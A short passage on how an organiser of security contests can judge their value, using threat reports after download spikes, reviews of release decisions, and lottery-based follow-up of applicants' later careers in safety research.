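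Copies and threat reports are more useful as warnings. If a tool's downloads suddenly rise, the organiser can ask a security company whether attackers have started using it. A single confirmed case is worth investigating, even though it can't show whether the review works on average. The organiser can check whether, when deciding to release the tool, the reviewers missed the danger or saw it but expected publication to do more good.

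Career outcomes take longer to measure, but they help test the claim that contests train defenders. The follow-up should include people who registered but never submitted anything, because a survey of finishers would miss anyone the rules had discouraged. If an event has more applicants than places and chooses among them by lottery, the organiser can also follow those who weren't selected. If a larger share of contestants than of unsuccessful applicants were working in safety research two years later, that would be good evidence that the contest itself had helped.
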